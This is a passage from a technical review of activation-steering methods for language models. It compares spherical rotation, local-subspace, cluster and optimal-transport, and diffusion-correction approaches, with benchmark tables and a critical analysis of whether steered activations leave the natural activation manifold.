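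The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One score is how often the model assigns a true answer a higher probability than every false answer on a list. The other score, for answers the model writes itself, is the share judged truthful multiplied by the share judged informative. The table compares no steering, the additive method of Panickssery and colleagues, and Spherical Steering in two instruction-tuned models.

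| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, true answer ranked first | Llama 3.1 8B, free answers | Qwen2.5 7B, true answer ranked first | Qwen2.5 7B, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2% | 48.2% | 35.9% | 74.4% |
| Addition | 36.0% | 49.7% | 40.2% | 68.0% |
| Spherical Steering | 50.0% | 54.6% | 48.7% | 77.8% |

The gains in ranking are large, but Llama's free answers did not become more truthful. The share judged truthful stayed at 82%, and the improvement came from more informative answers. The gate opens mostly on activations that resemble those for incorrect answers. When the model scores a list of answers, steering could therefore lower the probability of the false ones just by disturbing their activations, which may explain the difference.

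In Qwen, adding the vector made 99% of free answers truthful but reduced the informative share from 89% to 69%. The prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, so the vector may have made it avoid answering. A weaker vector might have done less harm.

Llama's gains varied across five other multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 83% to 95% on COPA, which tests cause and effect, and from 75% to 89% on a test of choosing a story's ending. On the other three it rose by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and on one of them, BoolQ, addition did almost as well.

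### Is it the rotation or the gate?

The additive method in these comparisons had no gate, so the results don't isolate the effect of rotating. You et al. also tested rotation without the gate. In Qwen, this version still ranked answers better than addition did, but the quality of its free-form answers fell sharply once α passed 0.6. With the gate, quality held up even at α = 1.

They also compared ungated rotation with addition in Llama, at strengths that reduced the activations' effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they spread over) by the same amount. When effective rank fell by about 50, rotation was 8 to 10 points more accurate. The gate therefore can't explain all of rotation's advantage, though equal drops in rank don't guarantee equally strong steering.

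The missing comparison is between rotation and addition with the same gate. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one in *GGSS* for a different purpose, to reduce racial and gender bias in models that answer questions about images. They found no clear difference between straight and spherical steering in models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, but spherical steering did better in the 12-billion-parameter model. They attribute the improvement to scale, though that model also came from a different family.

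Using the same gate settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) matched gated rotations by their effect on neutral text and found that the gate opened wider on the task itself for some directions, which therefore got a stronger intervention than the matching indicated.

### Separating angle from length

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested the assumptions behind spherical steering on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They steered each model at a point three quarters of the way through its layers.

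At the last token of the prompt, the standard deviation of activation length was 6% to 9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. Across all prompt tokens, it was about 100% or more in every model, partly because the first token in Llama and Qwen can have a far longer activation than the rest. Natural activations therefore do not all lie on one sphere, and spherical steering uses a separate sphere for each.

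They then trained linear probes on the original activations, on activations scaled to length one, and on the lengths alone. Scaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes trained only on lengths scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance. This is good evidence that these concepts depend on direction, but length could still affect how well the model works even if it carries no information about them.

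To test that, they compared rotation with a form of addition that chooses a different strength for each token. Both gave every activation the same cosine γ with the steering direction s. If the activation starts with cosine c and length r, and v is the unit vector along the part of it perpendicular to s, the results are

rotation: r (γ s + √(1 − γ²) v)

addition: the same direction, with length r √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²)

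An activation that starts perpendicular to s becomes 5% longer under addition at γ = 0.3 and 40% longer at γ = 0.7. At high γ, addition generally gave much lower perplexity on ordinary text than rotation and better scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Both methods produced the same directions, so the damage from rotation must have come from keeping the length fixed.

Aparin and Gaintseva confirmed this by rotating each activation and then multiplying its length by a constant. The table gives perplexity relative to the unsteered model, averaged over models and datasets. The last column gives the improvement on the steering task, in percentage points, when the length stays the same.

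| Target cosine γ | Length × 0.9 | Same length | Length × 1.1 | Length × 1.2 | Task improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.59 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.03 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.72 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.45 |

At γ = 0.7, making activations 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8. For the Llama and Qwen models, a 20% increase is more than two standard deviations of activation length at the last prompt token. The longer activations were therefore less natural in length but did less damage, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that keeping the length fixed protects the model by keeping activations natural.

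Length matters less in practice than this suggests. A perplexity 83.5 times the normal level still means the model is broken, and most of the task improvement was already present at γ = 0.3, where length made almost no difference.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information other than the steered concept. But the next block divides the length out, so its input is the same in every column of a row. Length can matter only when later blocks add their outputs to the activation. Rotating a perpendicular activation to γ = 0.7 shrinks everything unrelated to the concept to 71% of its size, and later blocks compute their outputs from this distorted input. Those outputs have less weight in the sum when the activation is longer. If this explanation is right, the effect should weaken as steering moves closer to the output and disappear after the last block,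 where only the final normalisation remains.

Another comparison weakens the case that preserving an activation's length helps. Aparin and Gaintseva added one constant vector to every activation, with and without restoring the original length, and the two versions performed similarly. Rotating every activation by one constant angle also preserves length, but at high strength it raised perplexity far more than adding the vector did. The first token may be part of the reason. Its activation is unusually long, so adding a constant vector barely turns it, while rotating by a constant angle turns it as much as any other. Leaving that token unsteered would test this explanation.

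### An imposed sphere is not a fitted manifold

Spherical steering uses a sphere defined by a formula that fixes the activation's length. In a 4,096-dimensional space, that sphere has 4,095 dimensions, so a low-dimensional activation manifold would fill almost none of it.

Keeping an activation's length constant can do little to keep it near a curved manifold, as the weekday circle shows. If the idealised circle has radius 1, its centre is 5 from the origin, and its plane is perpendicular to the line from the origin to the centre, then all seven days have length 5.10 and lie on one sphere. Rotating from Monday to Thursday follows the shortest arc on that sphere, which cuts across the weekday circle. Halfway along, the activation still has length 5.10 but is 0.81 from the nearest day, the same as on the straight path.

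The target direction can cause a larger error. Suppose correct answers have activations near (10, 1) and incorrect ones near (10, −1). The difference of means points along (0, 1), at right angles to the groups' shared component, (10, 0). Correct answers lie 5.7 degrees above the horizontal axis and incorrect ones 5.7 degrees below it. Slerp towards the difference of means with t = ½ moves an incorrect answer to 42 degrees above the axis, far past the correct ones. Rotating towards the mean of the correct answers would avoid this.

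*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a data model under which the usual target makes sense, with positive activations clustered evenly around μ and negative ones spread uniformly over the sphere. Neither assumption holds in this example, and You et al. did not fit the distribution to their data.

Strong rotation can also remove information about the prompt. At t = 1, every rotated activation points along μ, so after normalisation the next block gets the same input whatever the text was. You and colleagues raised α from 0.5 to 1 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Truthful answers rose from 59% to 97%, but informative answers fell from 92% to 12%, even though every activation kept its length.

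Even two points with the same length and the same cosine can have different effects. If the target is the North Pole, rotation moves an activation due north to a chosen latitude, but every other point at that latitude satisfies the same two conditions. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, choose among these points by minimising

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

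where h and x are the original and steered activations, scaled to length one, and Σ describes how the model's other features are distributed. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the best point is the one slerp reaches. Otherwise a different point at that latitude usually disturbs them less.

Aparin and Gaintseva tried moving along the latitude, away from the slerp point. A shift of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, raised perplexity by a factor of 1.2 on average. Shifts along the main directions of variation in the activations raised it by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4, and random shifts by about 1.2. They tried only two directions of each kind, but the larger increase along the main directions doesn't fit the off-manifold explanation well, because a random shift should usually lead further from natural activations than a shift in a direction where they already vary a lot. It fits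 the measure of Nguyen and colleagues better. They estimate Σ from natural activations, so their measure counts a step as larger in directions where those activations are larger. A measure based on the density of natural activations would tend to count such a step as smaller.

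## Steering within local subspaces and between clusters

Spherical steering turns every activation towards the same target, but a shared direction can fail even in flat space. Suppose the negative examples of a concept form two equal clusters, at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and their positive counterparts sit at (0, 4) and (10, −4). Activations in the left cluster need to move up by 4 and those in the right cluster down by 4. But both classes have the same mean, (5, 0), so the difference-of-means vector is zero, and neither more examples nor a greater steering strength would help.

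Displacements in a real model are unlikely to cancel so exactly, but even partial cancellation causes problems. If two displacements of equal length are at right angles, their average points 45 degrees away from each and is 29% shorter. Some methods keep a single vector and trim it to fit the natural activations, either near each input or overall. Others compute several vectors and choose among them.

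### Following the local tangent space

Local tangent steering keeps one vector v but removes the part that points out of the manifold at the current activation h. It repeats three steps:

1. Find the k stored natural activations nearest to h, subtract their mean and run PCA. The top few directions, as the columns of a matrix U(h), estimate the tangent space.
2. Take a short step along the part of v that lies in this space: h' = h + η U(h)U(h)ᵀv, where η sets the step's length.
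3. Estimate the tangent space again at h' and continue from there.

A step along the tangent lands off the surface by a distance that grows with the square of the step's length, so the errors from ten steps, each a tenth as long, add up to only about a tenth of the error from one long step.

On the idealised weekday circle, this procedure moves the activation around the circle until v has no component along it. With the vector from Monday to Thursday, an activation that starts at Monday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday and stops 13 degrees beyond Thursday. But an activation that starts at any other day stops there too, so Saturday ends up near Thursday instead of at Tuesday. In the four-cluster example, projection doesn't help because there is no vector to project.

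Nobody seems to have published a test of the full loop on a language model. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) studied its hardest part, estimating the tangent space, to decompose activations rather than steer them. They trained a small network with 16-dimensional activations to add modulo 53 and reconstruct a sparse list of eight numbers at the same time. Its activations for addition lay on two circles spanning four dimensions, and the list took up eight others.

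PCA on neighbouring activations gave only a noisy estimate of this structure. Estimating tangent directions among the input embeddings and carrying them forward through the network with its derivatives worked much better. When the researchers kept only the part of each activation inside the tangent space estimated this way, the network still reconstructed the list but did no better than guessing on addition. This is expected because the vector from the origin to a point on a circle centred there is perpendicular to the circle's tangent at that point.

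The neighbour method can fail if it has too few activations, because k neighbours span at most k − 1 directions after centring. Mackey and colleagues note that collecting enough activations is impractical in high dimensions. The method can also fail if the neighbours are too close together to distinguish the surface from noise, or so far apart that the surface bends between them. In the web excerpts that Gupta and colleagues studied, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered. The nearest neighbours of a Monday activation would therefore probably be other Mondays in different contexts, and PCA would find the directions in which context varies rather than the direction from Monday to Tuesday.

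The method also fails at junctions between regions, where a point's neighbours come from each side and PCA mixes their directions. Mackey and colleagues trace much of the error in their small network to these junctions. A language model probably has many more of them, since each combination of active concepts can form its own region.

### One subspace for every input

A single subspace for all inputs avoids these problems, at the price of ignoring where each activation is. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, used one to shorten the needlessly long reasoning of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They computed a unit vector r from the difference in means between questions with very long answers and questions with short ones, and removed it at every layer and token:

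h' = h − α r(r·h)

As the steering strength α increased, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to maths problems first became shorter. Beyond α = 1.5 they grew almost to their original length, and one reply turned into an endless string of zeros. Huang and colleagues attribute this reversal to the part of the steering vector r that lies outside the main directions of variation in the activations. Ten principal components held over 70% of the variance, so they projected r onto a subspace of principal components before steering. The projected vector kept shortening answers at higher strengths and cut the number of tokens by up to 71%, with accuracy at least as good on several maths benchmarks.

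The result is useful, but it doesn't depend on curvature. Every input gets the same projected vector, as in the linear PCA baseline of the Curveball experiments. The rebound may have a simpler cause, since α = 1 already removes the component along r and anything higher reverses it. Besides overthinking, r also captures the difference between finishing an answer and starting one, because the researchers recorded activations at the end of the answer for the long examples but at the end of the prompt for the short ones.

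Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, added a trigger, so that steering happens only when an activation strays. They worked on the outputs of single attention heads while a model solved maths and coding problems. For each training problem with both right and wrong sampled solutions, they subtracted a head's mean output over the right solutions from its mean over the wrong ones. The main directions among these differences form the rows of a matrix B. At each token they compute

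d = ‖B(a − μ)‖²

where a is the head's output and μ is its mean over all correct solutions. If d exceeds a threshold taken from correct solutions, they replace a with

a' = a − α BᵀB(a − μ)

The fitted subspace contains the directions of error, although the abstract describes the correction as steering back to a "correctness manifold". The correction undoes movement along the error directions and leaves the rest of the output unchanged, whether or not the rest resembles correct reasoning.

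In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 47.8% to 53.0%, compared with 50.6% for the rotation method of Vu and Nguyen. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, accuracy was 60.4%, compared with 59.1% for rotation, a difference of two problems out of 164. On GSM8K, where the unsteered model already scored 86.0%, the gain was 0.7 points. The fixed steering methods had no trigger, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the subspace and how much came from leaving correct steps alone.

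### Regions with their own subspaces

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the whole activation space into regions and fitted a small subspace to each. They used a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model in which an activation from region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the region's centroid, the columns of Wₖ are its main directions of variation, z gives the position along those directions, and ε is noise. They fitted models with 1,000 to 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, to 100 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B. The fitting needs no labels.

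This gives two ways to steer:

towards a centroid: x' = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

within a region: x' = x + Wₖv

The vector v now sets the shift along the region's directions. In one region of Llama's activation space, moving to the centroid made genre words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance" more likely. Shifting along one direction within the region then made "fantasy" and "realms" more likely, and shifting along another did the same for "detective" and "spy".

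Moving towards a centroid can't overshoot, because α never exceeds 1 and the path ends at the mean of a group of natural activations. But at α = 1 every input ends at the same point, so the activation loses all information about the prompt. The steering benchmark hardly tests for this loss, because its only prompt was "I think that". A judge model rated the continuations for fluency and for the intended concept, and the researchers kept the best of 15 strengths.

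The median score for centroids was about twice that for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at Llama's earlier layer. Centroids also beat difference-of-means vectors in most settings. However, the target concepts differed: centroids were used to steer towards the themes of their own regions, while difference-of-means vectors were used to steer towards published descriptions of autoencoder features, which may be harder to produce. A trained steering vector and a plain instruction in the prompt both did better than all of these methods.

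The benchmark tested only steering towards centroids, and the evidence for steering within a region consists of examples. Another test by Shafran and colleagues suggests that position within a region matters for some information. They tried to change what Gemma computed by intervening on selected parts of the mixture model. Centroids alone worked as well as centroids and local directions together when the target was a city's continent (about 86% each). When the target was the model's choice of answer to a multiple-choice question, the score fell from 80% with both to 39% with centroids alone.

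The experimenter also has to choose the region. A judge model found that 61% of 670 regions shared their theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, so a concept often has several centroids. In the four-cluster example, sending everything to (0, 4) would move the right cluster to the left cluster's counterpart.

### Matching clusters by distance

Optimal transport is a way to decide which cluster should move where. Given two sets of points, it finds the way to move one onto the other that minimizes how far the points move in total, usually measured by squared distance. If both sets are normally distributed with the same covariance, the optimal move is to add the difference of their means to every point. Ordinary steering adds this same difference, so it is optimal transport under the assumption that the positive examples are a shifted copy of the negative ones.

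Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, replaced this assumption with clusters. Their method, CHaRS, runs k-means on each class to get source centroids aᵢ and target centroids bⱼ, then computes a transport plan P, where Pᵢⱼ is the share of the data that goes from cluster i to cluster j. An activation moves by a blend of the displacements between clusters:

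x' = x + α Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(x)(bⱼ − aᵢ), with wᵢⱼ(x) ∝ Pᵢⱼ exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖²/2σ²)

The exponential gives more weight to source clusters near x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

In the four-cluster example, the squared distance from each negative cluster is 16 to its counterpart and 116 to the other positive cluster, so the plan that minimizes squared distance recovers the right displacements. CHaRS adds a term that makes the plan stable and quick to compute but also blurs it. If the blurring constant equals the median squared distance, as in the released code, only 82% of each negative cluster goes to its counterpart, and the left cluster's displacement is about (1.8, 2.6) instead of (0, 4). With extreme blurring, both negative clusters move to (5, 0), where there are no activations. An activation at (5, 0) would not move under any of these plans, because the two displacements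 cancel.

Abdullaev and colleagues tested CHaRS on prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. In Llama 3 8B, a classifier marked 4.8% of continuations as toxic without steering, 1.9% with Linear-AcT (which shifts and rescales each entry of the activation separately) and 1.2% with CHaRS. They report that CHaRS did not degrade general language ability relative to Linear-AcT. But Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 9.17 to 9.32 with Linear-AcT and to 9.85 with CHaRS. In the two other models, CHaRS also had higher perplexity and slightly lower MMLU scores than Linear-AcT. Some of the additional reduction in toxicity may therefore come from CHaRS steering more strongly.

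CHaRS also had a somewhat stronger effect than a single vector in tests related to refusal. In a test of image generation, 44 people compared pictures made using CHaRS with pictures made using Linear-AcT. They preferred CHaRS for style 54% of the time when the target was cyberpunk and 79% when it was a sketch. Giving each cluster its own spread in every dimension, so that the method could reshape clusters as well as shift them, did not improve results.

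### Matching clusters one to one

In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also cluster both classes, but pair the clusters by direction instead of distance. They steer the attention heads where a linear probe best separates the classes. For each head, they form two to six clusters per class, consider every one-to-one pairing, and choose the one whose displacement vectors have the highest average cosine similarity with one another. They reason that these vectors should align because they all represent the same concept.

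At run time, one version of IDEEA applies the vector for the nearest centroid. The other, called min-perp, applies the vector with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, to keep as much of the activation's original meaning as possible.

The pairing rule works best when the displacements are similar, which is also when a single vector works best. It fails on the four-cluster example, where the correct pairing gives displacements of (0, 4) and (0, −4) and the wrong one gives (10, −4) and (−10, 4). The cosine is −1 in both cases, so the rule doesn't favor either pairing. If the lower positive cluster moves from (10, −4) to (10, −5), the rule selects the wrong pairing, because its cosine is −0.997 and the correct pairing's is still −1. Even with the correct pairing, min-perp couldn't distinguish the upward vector from the downward one, because a vector and its opposite have equally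 large components perpendicular to any activation.

The table gives scores on TruthfulQA that combine truthfulness and informativeness. The single-vector method uses one difference of means per head. SEA is an earlier method that projects activations onto fixed subspaces. The last column uses the positive and negative centroids nearest to each input, without pairing them.

| Model | No steering | Single vector | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp | Clusters without pairing |
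|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.873 | 0.785 | 0.661 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.835 | 0.792 | 0.798 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.798 | 0.820 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.815 | 0.663 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.777 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.271 | 0.572 | 0.489 |

Wang and colleagues report that min-perp improved on the unsteered model by 34% on average, compared with 16% for the single vector. About half of min-perp's average gain comes from Gemma 2 2B, whose score started very low and doubled. The single vector did better than min-perp in Mistral and the larger Gemma. Averaged over the six models, the single vector scored 0.66, clusters without pairing 0.70, the nearest-centroid version about 0.73 and min-perp 0.75. On average, using several vectors raised the score, and pairing them raised it further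 by about the same amount.

The gains varied on other tasks, which the researchers ran only on Llama 3 8B. Min-perp turned left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones 51% of the time, compared with 37% for the single vector in each head and 46% for the residual-stream method of Panickssery and colleagues. In a game about sharing money, the nearest-centroid version had the largest average effect, and the single vector had a slightly larger one than min-perp.

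Wang and colleagues also examined where steered activations land in one head of Llama 2. A single vector moved the negative activations into only part of the region that the positive ones occupy, and two vectors covered more of it. The off-manifold explanation needs this kind of evidence, but this is a two-dimensional picture of one head, and they did not measure how the activations' positions relate to text quality.

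### When many vectors beat one

Each additional vector has fewer examples behind it. Suppose N pairs of examples fall into K equal clusters, and each pair's difference equals its cluster's true displacement plus noise with total variance s². Let B² be the average squared distance between the clusters' displacements and their overall mean. A single vector has an average squared error of B² + s²/N, and separate vectors have an error of Ks²/N. Separate vectors are therefore more accurate if

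B² > (K − 1)s²/N

Using several vectors is worthwhile when the clusters need clearly different displacements and there are enough examples to estimate each one. Braun found that about 150 pairs gave a stable vector for most behaviours, so five clusters would need about 750 pairs by the same standard.

The method must also send each input to the right vector, and CHaRS barely does this with its released settings for toxicity, as Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, found. Let pᵢ be the share of the negative examples in cluster i, and Dᵢ the average displacement that the plan gives it. Makarov proved that, for any transport plan,

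Σ pᵢDᵢ = v

where v is the ordinary difference of means. If wᵢ(x) is the weight that activation x gives to cluster i, its push differs from v by

Σ (wᵢ(x) − pᵢ)Dᵢ

If the weights match the cluster sizes, CHaRS is equivalent to ordinary steering, regardless of the plan. In the four-cluster example, equal weights leave every activation unchanged.

The released code clusters activations averaged over whole texts but steers individual tokens. The four centroids are close together and far from any single token, so each token is nearly the same distance from all of them. In the two models Makarov tested, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, the largest distance weight for a typical token was less than 1.3 times the smallest, and the average push was within 3% of v. CHaRS and a single vector at each layer were statistically equivalent in all eight tests, with margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity.

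Makarov then clustered individual tokens and blurred the plan much less, so that the resulting versions could differ from a single vector. The table compares each version with a single vector at steering strength 3, except in the perplexity columns, which use strengths that give equal toxicity.

| Version | Toxicity, Gemma | Toxicity, Granite | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
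| CHaRS with released settings | +2% | +1% | −1.4% | −0.3% |
| 32 clusters, nearest ones dominate | −39% | −61% | −7.2% | −12.5% |
| 4 clusters, nearest ones dominate | −31% | −18% | −2.9% | +1.9% |
| 32 clusters, nearly equal weights | −30% | −29% | −2.0% | −7.5% |

In the last row, the weights are nearly equal, so every token gets almost the same push. This version still achieved about three quarters of the best version's reduction in toxicity on Gemma and about half on Granite. Its push differs from v because small clusters count as much as large ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from finding a better single vector than v.

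The advantage of the 32-cluster version appeared mainly at high strength and was not significant at strength 1. On Gemma, it appeared with only one of two other toxicity classifiers. It remained after quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. When the plan was blurred as much as in the CHaRS code, the same version destroyed the text at strength 3, perhaps because blurring pulls different clusters towards the same point.

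The largest reported gains from multiple vectors come from a model that answers questions about images. In *MAST*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) steered LLaVA-v1.5-7B on questions about spatial relations, counting, distance and depth. They grouped examples of each question type into five clusters and chose the most central example of each cluster as its representative. For each new question, they blended the vectors from the three most similar representatives.

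Average accuracy rose from 50.9% to 68.0%. Panickssery and colleagues' method, which used one vector for all four kinds of question, scored 49.7%, and a random vector of matched length scored 52.3%. In a stronger model, Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy rose only from 77.4% to 80.8%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure of single vectors to conflict between clusters. The cluster representatives' vectors had average cosines of 0.03 for distance questions and 0.36 for counting. But each vector comes from a single example, so it is noisy. If single-example vectors have an average cosine of q with their overall mean, their average cosine with one another is about q². Based on estimates from Braun's experiments, q² would be about 0.25 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.06 for the least steerable, even without clusters. Comparing cluster means would measure conflict better.

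Using different directions for different groups of activations doesn't guarantee better steering. Small steps in *Curveball Steering* also pointed in different directions for different groups, yet the method lost half of its comparisons on open-ended replies. Another method with several clusters, used as a baseline by Chen and colleagues, raised LLaVA's average by only 0.1 points.

Some of the gain may also be largely unrelated to vision. The distance questions are about which of two objects is nearer to a third, so guessing should score about 50%, but LLaVA scored 23% without steering and 40% with it. LLaVA may often have answered in a form that didn't count, and steering may have partly corrected this. The four kinds of question are also four different tasks, and matching a question to its nearest representative identified the task 77% of the time. Testing one vector per task, chosen in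 the same way, would show how much of the improvement requires clusters within a task.

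## Correcting steered activations with generative models

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), Luo, Feng and colleagues steer activations in the usual straight line, then correct the result. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce realistic activations. After each steering step, this network, which they call a generative latent prior, moves the activation back towards natural ones.

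### Learning to turn noise into activations

The training data were one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, recorded on web text. Luo and colleagues did this for versions of Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They first rescaled the activations so that every entry had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each training step then mixes a real activation z₀ with random noise ε:

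z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The noise level t is a random number between 0 and 1. As t increases, the mixture moves from the activation to the noise with constant velocity ε − z₀. The network u receives only the mixture and the noise level, and training minimises its error in predicting that velocity:

‖u(z_t, t) − (ε − z₀)‖²

Many combinations of activation and noise give the same mixture, so the best prediction is the average velocity over all of them, weighted by how likely each is. Following the predictions backwards therefore leads towards activations that could plausibly have produced the mixture. Starting from pure noise at t = 1 and taking small steps down to t = 0 generates a new activation.

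The network handles one token at a time and doesn't receive the surrounding text, so it can learn which activations are common but not which ones suit a particular sentence.

### Adding noise to a steered activation

The correction starts part of the way along this process:

1. Add the steering vector as usual.
2. Rescale the result and mix it with noise at level t₀ = 0.5, so that half the mixture is the steered activation and half is noise.
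3. Follow the network's predictions from t = 0.5 down to 0 in 20 steps, then undo the rescaling.

The starting noise level t₀ sets how much the network can change the activation. With very little noise, the network returns the activation almost unchanged, including any damage from steering. At t₀ = 1, the noise erases all information about the prompt and the steering.

A flat example shows what happens in between. Suppose natural activations form a normal distribution, with standard deviation σ in the direction of the push (after rescaling). Perfect denoising then keeps this fraction of the push:

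(1 − t₀)σ / √((1 − t₀)²σ² + t₀²)

| Natural standard deviation along the push | Kept at t₀ = 0.25 | Kept at t₀ = 0.5 | Kept at t₀ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| 1 | 95% | 71% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 10% | 3% |

Denoising mostly keeps a steering push along directions in which activations vary a lot and removes it along directions in which they hardly vary. This is a softer version of the projection onto principal components that Huang and colleagues used, and it doesn't require the activation manifold to be curved. Along each direction, denoising also shrinks the prompt's own information by the same fraction as the push and replaces what is lost with random values.

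If the activations are curved or clustered, the network can do more, because its correction depends on where the activation is. But it isn't given the intended target of the steering. On the idealised weekday circle, adding the "three days later" vector to Saturday gives a point closest to Friday instead of Tuesday, and a network that had learned the seven days perfectly would most likely move that point the rest of the way to Friday.

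### Has the network learned the distribution?

Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance:

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where m₁ and m₂ are the means of the two sets and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices. For the smaller Llama, the largest network scored 0.53. Two separate samples of real activations scored 0.22, so 0.22 is the floor. Reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder scored 1.99, although they had the advantage of starting from real activations. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which Luo and colleagues used for most of the steering tests, the gap was much smaller: 5.93 for the network and 6.91 for the autoencoder, with a floor of 2.60.

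These scores provide little information about curvature. The Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances, so samples from a normal distribution fitted to the activations would score close to the floor.

Luo and colleagues also tested the correction on its own. They noised and denoised unsteered activations in the same way, put them back into the larger Llama and measured its loss on ordinary text. The loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the autoencoder's reconstructions. The correction therefore does little harm to activations that don't need correcting, even though noise makes up half of the mixture.

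### Better text at the same concept score

In their steering tests, Luo and colleagues ran each method at many strengths and compared concept scores at equal fluency. In the first test, they steered along the directions of 500 random features from a sparse autoencoder, and a judge model scored how well the text matched each feature's description. In the second, they steered 1,000 text openings towards positive or negative sentiment. In the third, they steered the instruction-tuned Llama with vectors for three persona traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). The diffusion model in this test was trained on activations from the base version.

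The corrected text had higher concept scores than the uncorrected text at the same fluency in all three tests. In one sentiment example, the uncorrected model continued the phrase "as a young child," by repeating "I was a very good student". At a steering strength with the same average fluency, the corrected model wrote about a child fascinated by a story.

The two methods sometimes matched in fluency when both produced poor text. The published persona examples come from steering strengths at which both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency. The judge for the autoencoder features also didn't score whether the text answered the prompt. When the corrected model was asked to solve a cubic equation while being steered towards proper nouns and dates, it invented a history of the equation and never solved it.

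In the sentiment tests on the smaller Llama, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. This fits the idea that strong steering pushes activations off the manifold, but it has little bearing on the failures of mild steering, such as when steering moves some inputs in the wrong direction while the text stays fluent.

Better diffusion models also gave better corrections. Their training loss fell smoothly with the amount of computation C:

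L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 C^(−0.169)

Each 60-fold increase in computation halves the gap between the loss and its floor of 0.52. In the smaller Llama, concept and fluency scores for positive sentiment both rose as this loss fell. Learning the distribution of activations therefore seems to help, since a badly trained network should have worked about as well if any blurring were enough. But a better network also preserves more of the prompt, which could improve the text by itself.

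### Is it repairing the activation or changing the push?

In tests by Luo and colleagues, denoising improved fluency at the same concept score. The off-manifold explanation predicts this result, which is among the more direct evidence for it. However, denoising also changes how far and in what direction steering moves the activation, which could improve the text for other reasons.

The published examples suggest that the correction weakens the push. To match the fluency of uncorrected steering, the corrected version used a strength of 1.6 instead of 1.2 for sentiment and 3 instead of 2 for the evil persona. But uniform weakening can't explain the better results, because shortening every push by 25% would give the same results as ordinary steering at a lower strength, which the comparison already included. Weakening could help only if it varied between tokens and was greatest where the push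 does the most damage.

It is at least as plausible that denoising helps by changing the direction of the steering vector. Azizi and colleagues improved steered text by removing a small part of the vector, and denoising may remove similar parts because it shrinks the vector in directions where natural activations hardly vary.

A control could separate these explanations by imitating the corrected push without the repair. For each token, let Δ be the corrected activation minus the original one. Two alternatives would then replace the correction:

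- To test weakening, add βv, with β chosen at each token so that the step goes as far along v as Δ does.
- To test redirection, average Δ over many tokens and add that average everywhere as an ordinary steering vector.

The experimenter would tune all the methods to reach the same concept score and then compare fluency. If either alternative matched the full correction, a return to the manifold would not be needed to explain the benefit. If the full correction still did better, the benefit would depend on where each activation had landed, as the off-manifold explanation predicts. Replacing the diffusion model with a fitted normal distribution would then show whether curves and clusters matter or a flat description is enough.

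Matching interventions in this way is practical. Aparin and Gaintseva matched angles, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) matched random directions to difference-of-means vectors by how much they changed the outputs on unrelated prompts, succeeding in 94.7% of attempts. The random directions had almost no effect on the target behaviours, so disruption alone didn't explain the vectors' effect on them.

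### A no-steering control in proteins

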